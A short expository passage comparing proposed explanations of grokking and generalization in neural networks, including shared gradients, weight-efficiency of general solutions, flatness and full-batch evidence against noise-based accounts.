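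Researchers still use the idea that general solutions win because they serve many examples. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that large language models generalize because different examples produce shared gradients, which lead to shared solutions. Shah moved on to a different explanation in a 2023 paper with Vikrant Varma and others. According to Harwani's summary, the paper proposes that a network switches to the general solution once that solution needs smaller weights than memorization does. This explanation keeps the contrast between a complicated memorized solution and a simple general one, but no longer relies on the network discovering the general solution by chance.

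Grokking occurs in full-batch training, so it does not require batch noise. This rules out the simplest versions of the flatness conjecture and the random walk explanation, which depend on that noise. Harwani's flat networks that failed to generalize are evidence that flatness alone is not enough to cause generalization, although it may still speed it up. Shah's original account is hard to reconcile with networks that improve internally for thousands of steps before their answers improve. No result contradicts Pope's account as directly, partly because nobody has isolated the reinforcement it depends on.
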